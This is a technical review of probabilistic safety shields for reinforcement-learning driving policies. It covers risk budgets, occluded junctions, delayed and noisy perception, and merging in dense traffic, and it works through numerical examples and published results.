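Bouton and colleagues claim that the trained policy satisfies the formula with at least the chosen probability. The lorry example shows that the check at each step does not guarantee this. The claim does hold for a policy that takes one risky action and then only the safest ones. Risks of this kind were evidently rare in their test, since even choosing at random among the permitted actions caused no collisions.

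The guarantee can also fail without a crash. If the car can still cross later, waiting has a high success probability, so the shield permits it at every step. A policy that always waits passes every check but never reaches the goal, so it cannot satisfy the formula. The reward must therefore encourage the car to cross.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) had already warned in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that a sequence of bad choices could violate the specification with high probability. They describe a stricter test that assumes the worst possible choices after the present action. This test limits the total risk, but it can leave the car with no permitted action and may be too restrictive to be useful. In the lorry example, it would assume that the car stays close for ever, which makes a crash almost certain.

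### Carrying a risk budget

One fix is to track how much risk the car may still take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a number q to each state, the highest crash probability allowed from that point on. At the start of a drive, q equals the total crash probability that the engineer accepts.

When the policy chooses an action, it also chooses a budget q(s′) for every state that might come next. These budgets have to meet two conditions:

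$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q, \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here β(s′) is the lowest crash probability any policy can achieve from s′, or a slightly higher estimate of it. The first condition prevents the average budget from growing. The second ensures that the car can always stay within the budget it receives. In a crash state β is 1, so the policy has to allocate a budget of 1 to every possible crash.

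The total risk therefore stays within the initial budget. After any number of steps, the average budget is at most the initial one. Every drive that has crashed by then has a budget of 1, and no drive has a negative budget, so the share of crashed drives cannot exceed the average budget and thus cannot exceed the initial one.

In the lorry example, a budget of 0.0001 allows one step close to the lorry. That step uses 0.00009 and leaves about 0.00001 for the rest of the drive. A second step would also need 0.00009, so the shield blocks it. The shield also allows random choices, so the policy could instead stay close with a probability of about 11% and drop back otherwise.

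The shield must never underestimate β, but ordinary value iteration can. If a program computes crash probabilities by starting from zero, its values rise towards the true ones, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. Bouton and colleagues compute success probabilities instead, so stopping early makes an action look riskier than it is. In the example of the waiting car, stopping after seven rounds would give waiting a success probability of 0.99987, and the shield would wrongly reject it.

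The shielded PPO policies were tested on grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states, but not on traffic. They stayed within risk limits of 0.1 to 5% during both training and use, and earned more reward than two standard methods that build the safety limit into the learning algorithm. They mostly learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly where the quickest route was dangerous.

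Choosing the budgets in advance also avoids a limitation of simpler shields. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield which uses only the car's history and proposed action cannot keep every policy within a risk limit without interfering with some safe policies, unless that limit is 0 or 1.

The proof uses an example like this one. A coin toss sends a car down one of two roads. On each road it can drive safely or recklessly, reckless driving always ends in a crash, and the accepted crash risk is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one road is within the limit, but one that is reckless on both always crashes. When the shield detects reckless driving on the left road, it has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If it always intervenes, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. If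 it never intervenes on either road, the total risk can reach 100%. With budgets, the policy must set a risk budget for each road before the toss, for example 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

For policies that make no such commitment, Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep a running total of the extra risk taken so far. Their optimistic shield assumes the policy would have been as safe as possible on the roads it did not take. In the lorry example, it would allow one close step and block the second. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it would let the car drive recklessly on either road after the coin toss. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other roads. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

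Between these extremes, Heck and colleagues build a shield from logged driving decisions. The shield initially allows only the safest actions, then adds each logged choice if the worst policy allowed by the expanded shield is still within the limit. This shield was considerably more permissive in their experiments, but building it can require a very large log.

*RECREG* (2026) instead gives each time step its own risk budget, and the budgets add up to no more than the total. The shield permits an action only if taking it and then switching to a safe backup policy keeps the risk below that step's budget. The scheme is simple but can be wasteful. Dividing a total of 0.0001 equally over a 100-step drive gives each step 0.000001, and the car may not stay close to the lorry for even one step.

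All these guarantees depend on the transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from data and gives each one a range instead of a single value. The shield assumes the most dangerous probabilities within those ranges. For example, if an event never occurs in 1,000 observations, the best single estimate of its probability is zero, but a 95% range of the kind the paper uses extends to about 0.37%, which is 37 times the risk allowed by λ = 0.9999.

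In the tests, shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level when they had small or moderate amounts of data. Shields based on ranges met it, but with somewhat lower reward. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

Two other methods learn while the car drives. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities during exploration and recomputes the shield from them. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model and applies a risk budget to a learned estimate of future cost. Its guarantee covers the average cost and depends on how accurate that estimate is.

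### A threshold relative to the safest action

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed limit. They published a later version of the work as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Their shield permits an action a if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a')$$

where the risk of an action is the lowest crash probability achievable after it. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 everything passes.

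These illustrative values show that the two rules can disagree in both quiet and dangerous traffic. A threshold of λ = 0.9999 corresponds to a risk of 0.01%.

| Situation | Risk of braking / keeping speed / accelerating | Permitted with λ = 0.9999 | Permitted with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at a quiet junction | 0 / 0 / 0.002% | All three | Braking, keeping speed |
| Light traffic | 0.0001% / 0.00015% / 0.002% | All three | Braking, keeping speed |
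| Another car cuts in | 10% / 15% / 60% | None, so the car brakes | Braking, keeping speed |

The relative rule always allows at least one action, because the safest action passes by definition. Jansen and colleagues chose it for situations in which every action is risky and a fixed limit would forbid them all. A fixed λ with Bouton and colleagues' fallback also handles these situations, but it is stricter because it allows only the safest action.

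If standing still at a junction carries no risk in the model, the relative rule blocks any action with a risk above zero, so the car in the first row could not pull out. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when progress stalls, but no value above zero would help here. A fixed λ suits the crossing task better because it sets how much risk is acceptable in exchange for getting across.

Neither rule limits the total risk of a drive. Heck and colleagues show that the relative rule can permit a series of actions whose combined risk exceeds any intended limit, and they say that δ is hard to tune.

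Jansen and colleagues look only a fixed number of steps ahead, 10 in their experiments. They do this because the probability of a violation over an unlimited time is often 1, and because errors in a learned model build up. Bouton and colleagues can use an unlimited horizon because a crossing ends when the car reaches its goal.

In Pac-Man with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. But in larger mazes with three or four ghosts, the shield's 10-step horizon was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, and in the largest maze the player won no games with or without the shield. Computing the shields took from about 10 minutes to 5.5 hours on a single processor core.

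### Size and readability of a computed shield

A computed shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for each state without showing why they are permitted. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed such tables for highway-env and condensed them into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

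The highways have two or three lanes, and the ego vehicle's speed is either fixed or adjustable. The shield enforces a distance of 20 metres and allows no risk, so these tables measure the method's size and speed but don't test a threshold such as 0.9999. The last three columns give the number of nodes in each tree.

| Highway | Table entries | Time to compute | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level trees (average) |
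|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 0.1 s | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, adjustable speed | 3,553 | 0.7 s | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | under 2.7 s | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, adjustable speed | 232,216 | 50 s | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The times are short because each task includes only one or two other vehicles. Even so, the largest table has about 650 times as many entries as the smallest.

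The first-level tree sorts states into four groups. Every action is acceptable in safe states, but only some are in critical states. In dangerous states, all actions exceed the risk limit and the shield permits only the safest. In unsafe states, the car has already broken the rule. A second-level tree then gives the permitted actions for one group of similar states. For example, if the ego vehicle is beside a car in the next lane, it may not change into that lane.

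A third tree shows engineers why the shield blocked an action. The program lists the most likely sequences of events that lead from the action to a violation, stopping once their combined probability exceeds the accepted risk. One such tree, for a robot on slippery ice, shows an 8% chance of falling into a hole after a step north, above the 7.5% limit.

The trees classify every state exactly as the table does, so condensing the shield does not weaken it. But the trees stay small only if an engineer supplies suitable questions, such as how far the car can still travel before it has to act. Splitting the explanation into levels does not always keep the trees small either, since one second-level tree for the two-lane highway with adjustable speed has 81 nodes. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the trees easier to understand.

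On the three-lane highway with adjustable speed, the car crashed a few times during shielded training, although the shield was set to allow no risk. Rieder and colleagues attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the traffic model. The trees reproduce the shield exactly, so they contain the same errors, and an engineer would have to know how highway-env's traffic moves to spot these errors.

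## Occluded intersections and uncertain observations

A shield that looks up success probabilities requires the correct current state. If a building hides an approaching car, the shield looks up the probability for an empty road instead of the actual situation, and can allow the vehicle to cross into the hidden car's path.

A belief state avoids this mistake by assigning a probability to each possible situation. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a junction, and there is a 10% chance that a building on the left hides an approaching car. If the road is empty, crossing is certain to succeed. If the car is there, crossing succeeds with a probability of 0.8. A shield that treats unseen cars as absent gives crossing a value of 1 and permits it. A shield that averages over the belief state gives it

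$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$$

This is below a threshold of λ = 0.9999, so the ego vehicle has to stay out of the junction until the chance of a hidden car falls below 0.05%.

It can lower that chance by creeping forward until it can see past the building. Suppose its sensors miss a visible car in 10% of readings and falsely report one in 10% of readings of an empty road. Each reading without a detection divides the odds of a car by nine. The odds start at 1 to 9 and fall to 1 to 6,561 after three such readings, a chance of about 0.015%, so the shield permits the crossing. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but sensors that miss a grey car in fog once may well miss it three times in a row.

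A simpler method places an imaginary car at the edge of the visible area and treats it as real. Crossing then has a value of 0.8, and the shield forbids it until the edge is far enough away that a car there could not arrive in time. This method doesn't require an estimate of how often cars come, but the ego vehicle has to treat every blind corner as occupied.

### Splitting a crowded scene into small cases

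In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) added a belief state to a probabilistic shield for a left turn at a T-junction. They also solved the combined model of the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian, which has about 23 million discrete states. The group had avoided doing this in its earlier study.

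Five recurrent neural networks estimate the state from the sensor data. Each network predicts where the car and the pedestrian are, even when an obstacle hides them, and how likely each is to be present. Bouton and colleagues trained the networks on different parts of 3,000 simulated trajectories, each 40 seconds long, so their predictions differ. The five predictions together serve as the belief state. While an obstacle blocks the view, the predicted chance of a car behind it rises, because new cars appear at a constant rate in the simulation.

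To handle busier scenes, the software forms every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. It always adds one unseen car and one unseen pedestrian, in case somebody emerges from a hidden area. With two visible cars, one visible pedestrian and one building, this makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 cases. The shield looks up the success probability of an action in each case and uses the lowest:

$$P(b,a) = \min_i P(b_i,a)$$

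Here b is the belief about the whole scene, and bᵢ is the belief about case i. The DQN's value for each action is also the lowest across the cases. The DQN is rewarded only for reaching the goal, since the shield handles collisions.

The five test scenarios separate the effects of noise, hidden cars and interaction between road users:

| Scenario | Other road users | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| a | One car from the left or right | Noisy |
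| b | One car, at first hidden behind an obstacle | Noisy |
| c | One car and one pedestrian, to whom the car gives way | Exact |
| d | One car turning left, which gives way if the ego vehicle has started to cross | Exact |
| e | A flow of cars and pedestrians, with obstacles | Noisy |

In the noisy scenarios, measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in position and 0.5 m/s in speed. The rates of missed and false detections were both 10%.

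Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with five policies: a rule-based driver with and without the networks, a plain DQN, and shielded versions of the rule-based driver and the DQN. The shielded policies had no collisions. Without a shield, the rule-based driver crashed less often in scenarios a and b when it used the networks' estimates instead of the raw detections. The plain DQN crashed more often than the rule-based driver in scenarios a, c and d.

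Crossing times were similar in the four simpler scenarios. In scenario e, the plain DQN crossed about twice as fast as the rule-based drivers, and the shielded DQN was nearly as fast. The shield therefore added little to the crossing time in this simulator. However, the networks trained on data from the same simulator, so they had learned how often cars appear in the test. On a real road, that rate varies with the junction and the time of day.

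### What the minimum and the average leave out

Using the lowest probability can be too cautious because each case omits most of the scene. Suppose a car is giving way to one pedestrian while another stands far from the crossing. In the case that includes only the car and the distant pedestrian, the car has no reason to stop. This case gives the highest risk, so it determines the result. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum may be too conservative in crowds.

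It can also be too lenient. If each of three cars leaves a success probability of 0.99995, the minimum is 0.99995 and the action passes the threshold λ = 0.9999. But if the three risks are independent, the true success probability is about 0.99985, which is below λ. The minimum also misses conflicts between two cars that require opposite responses. The earlier study had this problem with a car and a pedestrian, a pair the combined model now covers.

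Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes the same gap in a learned parking controller's shield, which checks each nearby pedestrian separately. The gap caused no problems in the simulated car park because hard braking is typically safe at low speed.

Within each case, the method relies on the QMDP approximation, which averages values computed for fully observed states:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

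These values are calculated as if the car will know the exact state from the next step onwards, so improving the view does not raise an action's value. In the example with the building, waiting and creeping forward both have a success probability of 1, although waiting reveals nothing about what is behind the building. Bouton and colleagues argue that a car moving towards its goal will improve its view anyway.

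The assumption can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose an action leads to a position from which the ego vehicle must brake if the hidden car is close and accelerate if it is further away. Each possibility has a safe response, so the average is 1, but if the ego vehicle still cannot detect the car, it must choose without knowing which response is safe.

Computing time is another limit. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars present, the software could not keep up with its 0.1-second decision step. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) calls a similar combination of belief states and safe reinforcement learning unsuitable for real-time driving because of its computing time. Bouton and colleagues had already argued that the step could be as long as 0.5 seconds and that the cases could run in parallel, but a longer step would commit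 the car to each action for longer.

### Imaginary cars and hidden pedestrians

Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, use an imaginary car instead of a belief state. For each section of the road ahead, their DQN receives the times when another road user will arrive and leave, and who has priority. Where a building conceals part of the scene, the software places an imaginary stationary vehicle at the start of the nearest concealed patch. If another road user has priority and the ego vehicle is about to pass the last point at which it could stop, the shield brakes at up to 7 m/s².

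The tests covered 1,000 episodes on randomly generated road networks, with 30 to 120 cars and 30 to 120 pedestrians. The study defines "collision rate" as the number of collisions divided by the average speed. The last column gives the approximate number of collisions, calculated by multiplying this rate by the average speed, which is presumably in km/h.

| Driver | Shield | Average speed | Collisions ÷ speed | Collisions |
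|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | No | 24.20 | 5.0 | 121 |
| The same, creeping at blind junctions | No | 21.04 | 2.43 | 51 |
| Accelerate to 50 km/h | Yes | 23.03 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Yes | 23.01 | 0.09 | 2 |
| DQN trained on large road networks | Yes | 19.80 | 0.10 | 2 |
| DQN trained on a minimal road network | Yes | 20.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The third driver just accelerates to 50 km/h and leaves everything else to the shield, yet it crashed only about three times, compared with 121 for the time-to-collision rule. Most of the safety therefore comes from the shield and its description of the road. The learned drivers were about 13% slower than the shielded Intelligent Driver Model. The shielded drivers' crash counts are too close to rank them by safety. Haritz and colleagues did not test a DQN without the shield. They report that the learned drivers did not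 cause the few collisions they were in.

Assuming that a car is stationary also misses the worst case for crossing traffic. From 20 metres away, a car that starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² takes 3.7 seconds to reach the crossing point, while one already travelling at 50 km/h takes 1.4 seconds.

In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead compute everywhere imaginary moving vehicles could reach, and limit the ego vehicle's speed accordingly. Their planner, which uses no reinforcement learning, optimises an exploratory trajectory and a fallback together.

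Worst-case assumptions are especially restrictive with pedestrians, because one could step out from behind any parked vehicle. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability of an accident. In its CARLA test, a parked truck hides pedestrians who emerge at random times and cross at 1 m/s. The software first simulates many drives from each combination of position and speed, with the car cruising until it sees a pedestrian and then braking. The share of drives without a collision is the safety probability Ψ.

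During the test, a cruise controller drives as long as Ψ is above a target of 1 − ε. Below the target, the car's acceleration has to satisfy

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -0.2\,\bigl(\Psi - (1-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

For example, if Ψ is 0.90 and the target is 0.95, Ψ has to rise by at least 0.01 per second. Far from the truck, the car usually does this by slowing down. Past a certain point, it accelerates to get clear.

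In one setting with a safety target of 95%, 49 of 50 runs were safe and the trip took 23.5 seconds. A controller that braked whenever it detected any hidden risk was equally safe but took 31.4 seconds. TransFuser, a learned driver without this protection, took 19.1 seconds but was safe in only 70% of runs. The method reduces the delay caused by worst-case braking, but 50 runs are too few to confirm that it meets the 95% target. The test also had the same pedestrian behaviour as the simulations used for Ψ.

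### Forecasts with a growing margin

Even when a car is in plain view, its position a few seconds from now is uncertain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) account for this in a shield for a DQN that chooses whether to wait at an intersection without signs or enter it with one of three accelerations. The shield predicts other cars' positions at constant speed and surrounds each car with a 2-metre margin for detection errors. The margin grows with every step into the future, at a rate fitted to the errors of past forecasts. If an action would make the ego vehicle's predicted position overlap one of these regions before the manoeuvre ends, the shield masks that action.

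Isele and colleagues trained each policy on 20,000 simulated crossings in SUMO and recorded no collisions. One policy learned to keep as far as possible from other cars, and the other learned to make them brake as little as possible. The distance-keeping policy often added a short delay in light traffic but took the first safe gap in heavy traffic, which a fixed larger margin could not do. The researchers also tested this policy on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, but report no collision figures for that test.

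The formal guarantee is much weaker than this record. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of an error of at least k standard deviations to 1/k², whatever the distribution. Isele and colleagues halve this limit because only errors in one direction are dangerous, but halving it is valid only if the errors are symmetric. Their margin of six standard deviations then limits the risk to 1/72, or 1.4% per car. Limiting it to 0.01% would require a margin of about 71 standard deviations, and no gap in traffic would then count as safe. The bound also assumes that other drivers are not trying to cause a crash.

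### Acting on old observations

Sensor data take time to reach the shield, and traffic moves in the meantime. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields for a known maximum delay. If a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction every half second, data that are 1.5 seconds old place the pedestrian anywhere within 3 metres of the observed position. The shield permits only actions that are safe for all of these positions. It records the ego vehicle's own actions since the observation, so those are known.

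The method extends the safety games of Alshiekh and colleagues. Its algorithm solves the game with no delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the algorithm discards it before continuing.

Cano Córdoba reports the CARLA tests in his 2025 thesis too. In one, another car approaches an uncontrolled intersection, and in the other, pedestrians use a crosswalk. The shield oversees a more reckless version of CARLA's own driver, not a learned policy. The shields prevented collisions in all the scenarios tested, with delays of up to 1.5 seconds. With longer delays, they braked earlier and for longer, and often switched on and off as the behaviour they guarded against did not occur. Rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no permitted action, though the car never broke the safety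 rule.

Delay also increased the time needed to compute the intersection shield, from 1.5 seconds without delay to 167 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. The CARLA tests do not measure lost travel time, but a grid-world test in the thesis gives some idea of how much delay can reduce performance. In that test, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. With a delay of three steps instead of none, the robot's average score under one of the action-replacement shields fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per game.

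### Wrong readings

Hidden or late information is more common in these tests than wrong information. Only Bouton and colleagues describe adding errors to the measurements:

| Test | Hidden road users | Information about visible road users |
|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues, scenario a | No | Noisy |
| Bouton and colleagues, scenarios b and e | Yes | Noisy |
| Bouton and colleagues, scenarios c and d | No | True state |
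| Isele and colleagues, SUMO | No | No added noise described; 2-metre margin |
| Haritz and colleagues | Yes | True state |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No added noise described |
| Cano Córdoba, CARLA | No | True state, up to 1.5 seconds late |

Research outside road driving has addressed perception errors more fully. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) keeps a list of every state the system could be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. It therefore requires a model of which events are possible, but not of how likely they are. In small grid-based tasks, learners that received the list without the shield still made unsafe choices.

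Such a shield would never let the car in the opening example cross based on clear readings alone, because no number of clear readings from sensors that sometimes miss cars can completely rule out another car.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests a less strict approach on a simulated aircraft that taxis using a camera. In conformal methods, the perception system outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. With the resulting shield, the aircraft was less likely to reach unsafe states than with shields that assume perfect perception. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out that the conformal guarantee can fail when the system visits different states in use than it did during data collection. A new driving policy can easily cause this difference.

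Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate how often each true state produces each reading, and give each rate a range that narrows as the data grows. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe enough under every belief consistent with those ranges. In the example, suppose the 10% miss rate came from 10 misses in 100 trials. A 95% range then extends to about 17.6%. At that rate, three clear readings leave a 0.08% chance of a hidden car, which is above the 0.05% limit, so the ego vehicle needs a fourth clear reading.

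This shield and its variants were safer than existing methods on four benchmarks, including aircraft taxiing and pole balancing. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version that samples possible beliefs instead of covering them all has no guarantee.

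## Merging in dense traffic and the cost of caution

Unlike a car at a blind junction, which can wait at the line until its view improves, a car on a motorway ramp runs out of road within a few hundred metres. In dense traffic, a worst-case distance check may reject every gap before the ramp ends. The fully shielded car in the urban intersection study completed less than a third of its trips, even though it had a safe place to wait.

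### Required gaps and available gaps

Suppose the merging car and the main-road traffic all travel at 25 m/s. With the RSS parameters used earlier for an automated car, the merging car needs 30 metres to the vehicle ahead. If the driver behind is human, takes a second to react and brakes at only 4 m/s², the same formula requires 78 metres behind. With 5 metres for the car itself, the gap must be 113 metres long.

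Suppose also that the cars in the target lane pass a given point at least one second apart, with otherwise random spacing.

| | 1,000 cars an hour | 2,000 cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 85 m | 40 m |
| Gaps of at least 113 m | 24% | 1% |
| Gaps of at least 65 m, enough if the car behind is also automated | 50% | 11% |

The higher flow is realistic for a busy motorway. Asgharzadeh (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Geometry and Control on Freeway Merge Bottleneck Capacity*, put the capacity of American merges without ramp signals at 1,745 to 2,048 cars per hour per lane, depending on the number of lanes.

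The merging car also encounters very few of these gaps. If it matches the speed of the traffic, it stays beside the same gap along the whole lane. If it slows to 20 m/s on a 200-metre acceleration lane, it drops back 50 metres relative to the traffic before the lane ends. In traffic of 2,000 cars an hour, that is enough to check about two gaps.

Human drivers often merge with less room than the 78-metre requirement allows. *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data* (2021) reports that, in recorded merges, half of the drivers who merged in front of another vehicle left a gap of less than 3 seconds, and a quarter left less than 2. At 25 m/s, 3 seconds is 75 metres, so the requirement would have forbidden more than half of these merges.

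If the shield rejects every gap, the car has to stop at the end of the ramp, which makes the merge harder. A car pulling out from rest needs a 117-metre gap to a human driver approaching at 25 m/s. Under the same spacing assumptions, it waits about 10 seconds for such a gap when traffic is 1,000 cars an hour, and nearly 5 minutes at 2,000. In the simulations of *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022), a low merging speed at one ramp also reduced flow on the main road, because vehicles there needed more spacing.

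Stopping can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes from 20 m/s to a stop on the ramp, and a driver following 30 metres behind at the same speed brakes equally hard. If the driver reacts in one second, the gap shrinks by 20 metres and the cars don't touch. If the driver is looking over a shoulder for a gap in traffic and takes two seconds to react, stopping safely would require a 40-metre gap, so the car hits the ego vehicle. Under RSS, the rear driver is to blame, but the shield's cautious braking helped cause the crash.

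### Gaps that open only after the car moves

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car may change lanes only if everyone else can continue undisturbed. They call it "over-cautious" because a car that followed it would block traffic. Under RSS, the merging car may therefore rely on the driver behind to brake if necessary. But the full safe distance must still exist when the car enters the lane, and in dense traffic that often requires another driver to make room.

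Drivers may not make room until the merging car has started to move over. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) define the start of a merge as the moment the front wheel crosses the lane boundary. Before then, the merging driver's intention is usually unclear to the driver behind. Afterwards, a courteous driver slows down and a rude one closes the gap. Merging drivers begin this negotiation even when the gap is shorter than they would normally accept. A shield that forbids crossing the line until the gap is long enough also prevents the movement that might have led the other driver to make room.

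The driver behind can also make room by changing lanes. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (Holley, D'sa and colleagues, 2024) models this reaction, which had received little study, using merges recorded by roadside laser scanners at eight American ramps. A simulator that omits this reaction makes merging look harder than it is.

The distance check allows some merges at crawling speed. In *Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway on-ramps* (2021), merging vehicles averaged 2.5 m/s, with 6.35 metres to the vehicle ahead in the target lane and 15.01 metres to the one behind. At that speed, the formula requires only about 2 metres ahead and 6 behind, so the average merge would pass. In traffic moving at 5 m/s with 2 metres between cars, however, a 4-metre car would need a gap of about 19 metres, which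 it can get only if another driver yields.

### A shield that never forces a merge

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much less demanding check. Its version of highway-env gives the ego vehicle a 70-metre merge zone, and vehicles start at 17 to 27 m/s. The policy chooses among the usual five actions twice a second.

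The low-level controller uses model predictive control, which plans steering and acceleration over a short horizon, carries out the first step and then plans again. To check a proposed action, the shield runs this planner without moving the car and uses the position predicted five steps ahead. For a lane change, it also calculates the stretch of lane that each other vehicle would cover at constant speed. If the car's predicted position is in one of these stretches, the shield replaces the lane change with deceleration. It also replaces accelerating or holding speed with deceleration when either would keep the car level with a vehicle in the target lane. The shield never initiates a merge, so the policy has to learn from its rewards and costs when to merge.

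Li and colleagues trained the policy in medium traffic and tested it for 400 episodes at each density. They report merging times instead of speeds. The table compares the full method with a version with a simpler learning target and no shield.

| Traffic density | Collision rate (full / no shield) | Success rate (full / no shield) | Average merging time (full / no shield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3% / 0.3% | 99.0% / 97.2% | 11.87 s / 12.08 s |
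| Medium | 0.5% / 0.5% | 99.5% / 97.3% | 11.46 s / 11.54 s |
| Low | 0.5% / 0.5% | 99.3% / 99.3% | 10.96 s / 10.99 s |

The full method merged slightly faster at every density, so the shield did not visibly slow merging. But the shield did not reduce collisions in these tests. A third version, with the shield and the simpler target, crashed about eight times in 1,200 episodes, compared with about five for the version without a shield. The shield did reduce the average cost, a measure of risk that counts collisions, predicted conflicts and pointless manoeuvres, from 0.23 to 0.02 in high-density traffic. This partly explains the higher success rate, because Li and colleagues count a merge as successful only if its total cost is below 0.5.

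A conventional planner that searches over sample trajectories merged 1.0 to 1.4 seconds faster than the full method but had higher collision rates, at 1.0 to 2.7%. The spacing formula, as printed, gives "high" density the longest gaps, yet every method merged most slowly at that density, so the formula is probably misprinted.

The shield can permit merges in short gaps because it assumes constant speeds and leaves no room for sudden braking. When it rejects an action, it substitutes deceleration without checking whether that is safe. The policy observes only vehicles on the main road, so the design doesn't account for a driver close behind on the ramp.

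### Abandoned manoeuvres in platoon joining

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, a connected car leaves a lane it shares with human drivers and joins the back of a platoon in a lane reserved for automated cars. The shield's time-to-collision test cut collisions to almost zero, but most of the runs that would have ended in a collision ended in an abandoned join.

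The table gives the share of joins abandoned when the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour. Double DQN is a variant of DQN in which one network selects the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces overestimates.

| Vehicles an hour in the mixed lane | DQN | Double DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
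| 2,000 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

More traffic in the mixed lane led to more abandoned joins with both DQN variants and fewer with PPO, so how much the same shield hinders joining depends on the policy. In this traffic, the shield restricted the DQN variants less in practice than using the time-to-collision rule as a penalty in the reward. With the penalty, both completed fewer than 90% of their joins, mostly because they joined in the wrong place or did not finish. With the shield, DQN completed 91.6 to 93.7% and double DQN 95.5 to 97.1%. PPO completed slightly more joins with the penalty.

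Abandoning an attempt to join a platoon causes little trouble because the car can stay in its lane and try another platoon later. If 3 to 8% of cars on a ramp abandoned their merges, those cars would have to stop where the lane ends. An abandonment rate from platoon joining therefore understates the problems the same shield would cause on a ramp.

### Shields for connected cars

In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche (2025) give every car its own shield, based on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The controller may choose only inputs that satisfy

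$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

where η is between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. A small η also makes the controller respond early, because h can shrink only gradually.

Here h is the gap minus a required minimum, which is the distance travelled in half a second plus a small buffer. With η = 0.0325 and 15 checks a second, a car with 10 metres to spare must have at least 9.7 metres to spare at the next check and 6.1 metres after one second. An optimiser finds the smallest change in speed that satisfies this condition, assuming the worst acceleration by the other car. If no speed satisfies it, the optimiser allows a violation but penalises it heavily, so the guarantee holds only when such a speed exists.

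Steering is rule-based. A car may change lanes only if the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane both satisfy the condition. If either gap stops satisfying it during the lane change, the car steers back to its original lane.

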